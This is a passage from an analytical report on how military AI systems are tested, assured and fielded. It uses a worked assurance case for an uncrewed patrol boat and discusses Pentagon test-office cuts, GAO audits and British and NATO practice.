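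The organisers had a reason to cancel the opponent's successes, since thousands of people were waiting to train and the exercise had other things to test. But an opponent whose successes can be cancelled isn't free to act as a real enemy would, and evaluators should at least record the cancelled result. A few games can also easily miss a weakness. An American officer improvising as an Iranian or Chinese commander still has American ideas about what a clever attack looks like.

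### Battlefield data as test evidence

Footage of real combat shows conditions that a simulator can only approximate, and Ukraine has recorded a great deal of it. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers drone crews' recordings, had collected 2 million hours of video since 2022. Testers can use this footage to check a classifier against real smoke, mud and camouflage, or to check whether a simulator's jamming resembles jamming at the front.

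The footage comes from one war at one time. Good results on Russian vehicles in Donetsk in 2024 don't show that a classifier can recognise Chinese ships in the Pacific, or even the same Russian vehicles after their crews have changed the camouflage netting. Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting works for large offensives against targets without camouflage. Those conditions may fit Iran's fixed bases much better than the Ukrainian front, so results from either war could mislead a planner preparing for the other.

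Recordings can also leave out failures. Suppose a force launches 100 drones, and jamming cuts the video link to 60 of them before they see a target. The other 40 send back footage, and 30 of those hit. An analyst with only the footage will calculate a success rate of 75%, but the rate for all 100 drones is 30%. Testers therefore need the launch records as well as the video.

Soldiers rarely check in person what a drone hit, so many of the labels on battlefield video are guesses by someone watching a screen. An opponent who knows that developers retrain on this video can deliberately stage some of it, for example by parading decoys. The National Academies warn that training data can be manipulated when a system is retrained in service, as well as before its first version.

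Comparing results before and after a system is introduced is also difficult. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US use of Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased when AI began to be used in targeting, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is a good reason to doubt promises that AI will reduce civilian harm, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change over the same period.

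All of this assumes that somebody collects the data. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." After a strike like the one on Minab, analysts normally carry out a three-stage assessment, and the last stage draws on all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered that stage, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. One US official disputed the implication, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the final stage. Either way, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran, and anyone testing the software they used, lacked the most useful evidence the war had produced.

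## Judging the evidence and deciding whether to field

Someone now has to decide whether to send the patrol boat to sea, based on a failure rate from simulation, a list of weaknesses from stress-testing and a set of planned responses to failure. An assurance case brings these together. It divides one claim about the system's safety into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each and an argument for why that evidence supports it.

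### An assurance case for the patrol boat

The main claim might be that the boat makes an unsafe approach in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters in peacetime coastal traffic, in winds up to force 5. Crossing a tow line counts as an unsafe approach. Suppose the evaluator has done the extra 68,000 simulated runs in ordinary conditions and seen no failures.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | Remaining doubt |
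|---|---|---|---|
| The boat is safe in ordinary conditions | No unsafe approach in 68,000 simulated encounters | The simulator's results match sea trials in these conditions | The sea trials included few close passes |
| Fog with dense traffic adds little to the overall rate | 250 unsafe approaches in 5,000 simulated encounters, or 5% | The boat meets these conditions in only 1 of 1,000 encounters | The real rate in fog could be 15% |
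| The boat keeps clear of tow lines | The classifier recognised 49 of 50 recorded tows | The recordings resemble the tows it will meet | All 50 were in daylight, and nobody has staged a tow at sea |
| The fallback prevents most developing accidents | The monitor detected 90 of 100 injected faults | The injected faults resemble real ones | Fog may blind the monitor and the classifier together |

Simulation supplies most of the numbers. The claim about tow lines came from failure-scenario planning, and nobody would have written it without the tow-line scenario. Stress-testing mostly adds doubts, because each weakness it finds is a reason to disbelieve one of the claims until someone has dealt with that weakness.

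The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. A sensible precaution is to pay someone else to look for flaws in the case, much as a red team looks for flaws in the system.

### Limited release or no release

The doubt about fog would justify a limited release, in which the commander keeps the boat in harbour whenever fog is forecast. If the forecast misses one foggy spell in five, even a 15% failure rate in encounters in fog with dense traffic would add only 0.3 unsafe approaches per 10,000 encounters. Ordinary conditions add at most 0.44, for a total of at most 0.74. The boat could therefore work in clear weather while testers stage the live fog trials, provided that nothing else adds many unsafe approaches.

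Tows could add up to 2.5 failures per 10,000 encounters. A restriction would help little, because there is no forecast for tows and neither the classifier nor the monitor reliably detects them. This uncertainty is reason enough not to release the system anywhere that tugs work.

The remaining allowance is 0.26 failures per 10,000 encounters. About 5 of those encounters involve tows, so the boat may fail in at most about 5% of tow encounters. Testers could show this by staging 57 tow encounters without a failure. But if the true failure rate is 2%, as the recordings suggest, the boat has only a 32% chance of getting through all 57. The programme might do better to change the design so that the boat goes around any close pair of vessels, whether or not it recognises a tow, and then test that rule.

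### Who tests, who judges and who accepts the risk

In the United States, contractors and government engineers share developmental testing, and each armed service has its own organisation for operational tests. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, oversees their work. DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes and assesses whether the testing was adequate.

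Under the Pentagon's safety rules, acquisition officials accept the remaining risk, rather than the testers or DOT&E. A service's acquisition executive accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. The people most exposed to the patrol boat's risk, such as ferry passengers and fishing crews, don't sign off on it, which is a good reason for the official who does to see the doubts about the boat as well as the claims made for it.

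A developer can get a favourable result without lying. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the simulated runs, which failures are unrealistic and whether to calculate risk per encounter or over ten years. A developer could make every one of these choices in its own favour and still be able to defend each of them.

Testers need more than formal independence, because they rely on programmes for access to data and models and for funding for digital tools. Air Force test officials told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. Officials from nearly half of the eight programmes GAO reviewed said they had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, which is when the government can most easily secure access to the contractor's models.

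CNAS recommends that contracts also require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI. This could decide whether the case for the patrol boat is sound, because if the supposedly simple monitor contains a neural network trained on the same pictures as the classifier, the two may fail together.

### Staged fielding and monitoring

Releasing a few boats first limits the harm if the assurance case is wrong. One boat has about 3,000 encounters in its first month. If it makes unsafe approaches at ten times the permitted rate, it will make three on average that month, with a 95% chance of at least one. Ten boats released together would make about 30.

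A clean month with one boat shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The programme could then release all ten in clear weather, giving 30,000 encounters in the next month, and allow them out in fog only after the live trials. It should write down the conditions for each step beforehand. It should be careful about sending a crewed escort, because other skippers may keep further away from two boats than from one, making the uncrewed boat look safer than it is.

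After release, the programme needs a threshold for recalling the fleet. Ten boats with a failure rate exactly at the limit would make an average of three unsafe approaches a month. If seven in a month triggered a recall, there would be a needless recall about once every two and a half years. If the failure rate tripled, the chance of triggering a recall in the first month would be about 79%. The programme should still investigate each unsafe approach as it occurs.

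Some signs of trouble appear sooner. The monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of encounters, which is about ten false alarms a day across the fleet. If that rises to 20 a day, the programme could notice within days that something has changed, such as the traffic or the condition of the cameras. But boats can't report failures they don't detect, so the programme also needs independent radar recordings and a way for other skippers to complain.

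In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Seven said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three didn't know whether they would be, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Four said they had not identified operational risks. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, which had reported 378 by February 2026.

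### When evidence expires

How much of the evidence expires depends on what has changed:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that mostly survives |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the classifier | Failure rates, search results and the classifier's record on tows | The simulator's models of the hull and the sea |
| Engineers fit a new engine | Turning distance, the fallback's switching distance and validation of the hull model | The classifier's accuracy on recorded pictures |
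| The boat moves to another port | The mix of conditions, and therefore the overall failure rate | The failure rate in each condition already tested |
| An opponent captures a boat | Results of attacks by testers who had no copy of the model | The failure rate in ordinary traffic |

A well-built assurance case makes updates to the system easier to manage, because an evaluator can see which claims depend on the part that changed. After the system is retrained, evaluators could repeat the 68,000 ordinary runs in the simulator in under five days. Live trials take longer, and if they need three weeks while the developers release a new version every two weeks, the live results will always describe an outdated version of the boat.

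The programme could group changes into less frequent releases. Testers could also run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded encounters. If the steering differs in 200 of them, testers could review those first, though the recordings can't show how other vessels would have reacted to the new steering.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Sources agree that the order left 30 civilian posts but disagree about how many there were before. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) gives 118 before the cut. A letter to Hegseth from two members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives 126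 and cites GAO. The order therefore cut about two-thirds to three-quarters of the civilian posts.

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. But by the appendix's figures, the number of programmes per post rose from about three to nearly six after the cuts, and would be about four with 45 posts if the list stayed the same length. Remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Their view of the risk is informed, but their own office had been cut, and their testimony is not a count of faults that the office missed.

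Many faster programmes get no DOT&E oversight. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding equipment quickly. If the patrol boat took that route, its own service would probably be the only judge of its tests.

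The public can also see less. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon described this as a security measure, according to POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight. In mid-August anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the same website, which makes the security reason hard to accept. POGO has published copies of the reports.

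Congress has pushed back, so far with limited effect. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. In August, the two members of Congress wrote that GAO's findings showed the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement, and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a December bill that is not yet law, includes sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, public access to its annual reports, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels such as the patrol boat.

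### The 2026 AI strategy and the audits

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy shortened the time available for testing. It required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and set a July deadline for first demonstrations of priority projects. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The Pentagon's manuals on testing AI and validating simulators are department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of them, but it can't waive the law requiring operational tests of major programmes before full-rate production.

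Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed the July deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four main aims but named no office to carry it out and provided no money for it.

GAO's audits suggest that the institutions were not ready for this pace. The December 2025 audit found that testing policies for the routes with the most weapons spending largely left out practices that successful companies use, such as involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles and collecting users' feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of the 13, according to the letter from Congress.

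GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) examined responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. The office in charge had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the office's staffing.

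An assurance case also needs a named person who accepts the risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 the Pentagon would not confirm who was running the Maven programme, and the Super Intelligence Office's website listed only its two most senior officials. People inside the department may know the names, but outsiders can't tell who is responsible if Maven fails.

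### British and NATO practice

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover a system's whole life and require the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. British forces also have a longer tradition of assurance cases for safety, known as safety cases. A US programme can meet most of its formal duties by completing the required tests and approvals, while a British one must also explain in writing why the evidence shows the system is safe enough.

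A written safety case can still be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. People could easily make the same assumption about a patrol boat that had no incidents in its first year.

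NATO's members mostly test their own weapons. The alliance's 2021 AI strategy sets shared principles, including that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. A 2024 revision calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. The principles don't set how many encounters a patrol boat must complete, so two allies could follow them and reach different decisions. An ally that receives an assurance case can at least check whether the evidence covers its own waters, which it can't do with a certificate that records only a pass.

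### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster fielding point out that a weapon can't protect anyone while it is still being tested. In 2025 GAO found that major US programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 in 2019. Jones argues that DOT&E sometimes asked for new tests late in development, which forced developers to redo work, and that programme offices often found its process opaque. He favours continuous evaluation, in which DOT&E would have open access to test data but could no longer hold up a programme by refusing to approve its plan.

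The evidence that oversight causes most of the delay is weak. Jones himself cites a 2015 GAO study that found significant disputes between DOT&E and programmes in fewer than 10% of cases, usually with only modest effects on cost and schedule. GAO's 2025 audit attributes many of the delays during testing to unrealistic plans. Testing can still waste time. Air Force officials told GAO that testers had often held back their findings until the final report was signed, so developers started fixing faults later than they could have.

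Critics of reduced testing argue that it leaves troops to discover the faults. The usual example is the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam after inadequate testing and helped persuade Congress to create DOT&E in 1983. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushing may not speed up adoption, because operators stop using a system if they don't know when it will fail.

Either side can be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose crewed boats patrol a mined strait until uncrewed boats replace them, and one sailor dies every two months on average. Another six months of testing would then mean three more deaths on average. Suppose also a 20% chance that the uncrewed boat has a serious fault that would kill ten people before anyone understood it, and that the tests would certainly find it. Testing would save two lives on average, fewer than would be lost during the delay, so the boat should go to sea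 now. If the chance of a fault were 40%, testing would save four lives on average, and the boat should wait.

If the same tests took only two months, the delay would lead to one death, and the tests would be worth doing even at 20%. Involving testers early and giving them the contractor's models might therefore save more lives than waiving tests or prolonging them. The calculation also assumes that the fault causes accidents by chance, but an opponent who discovered it first could wait and use it against the whole fleet on the same day.
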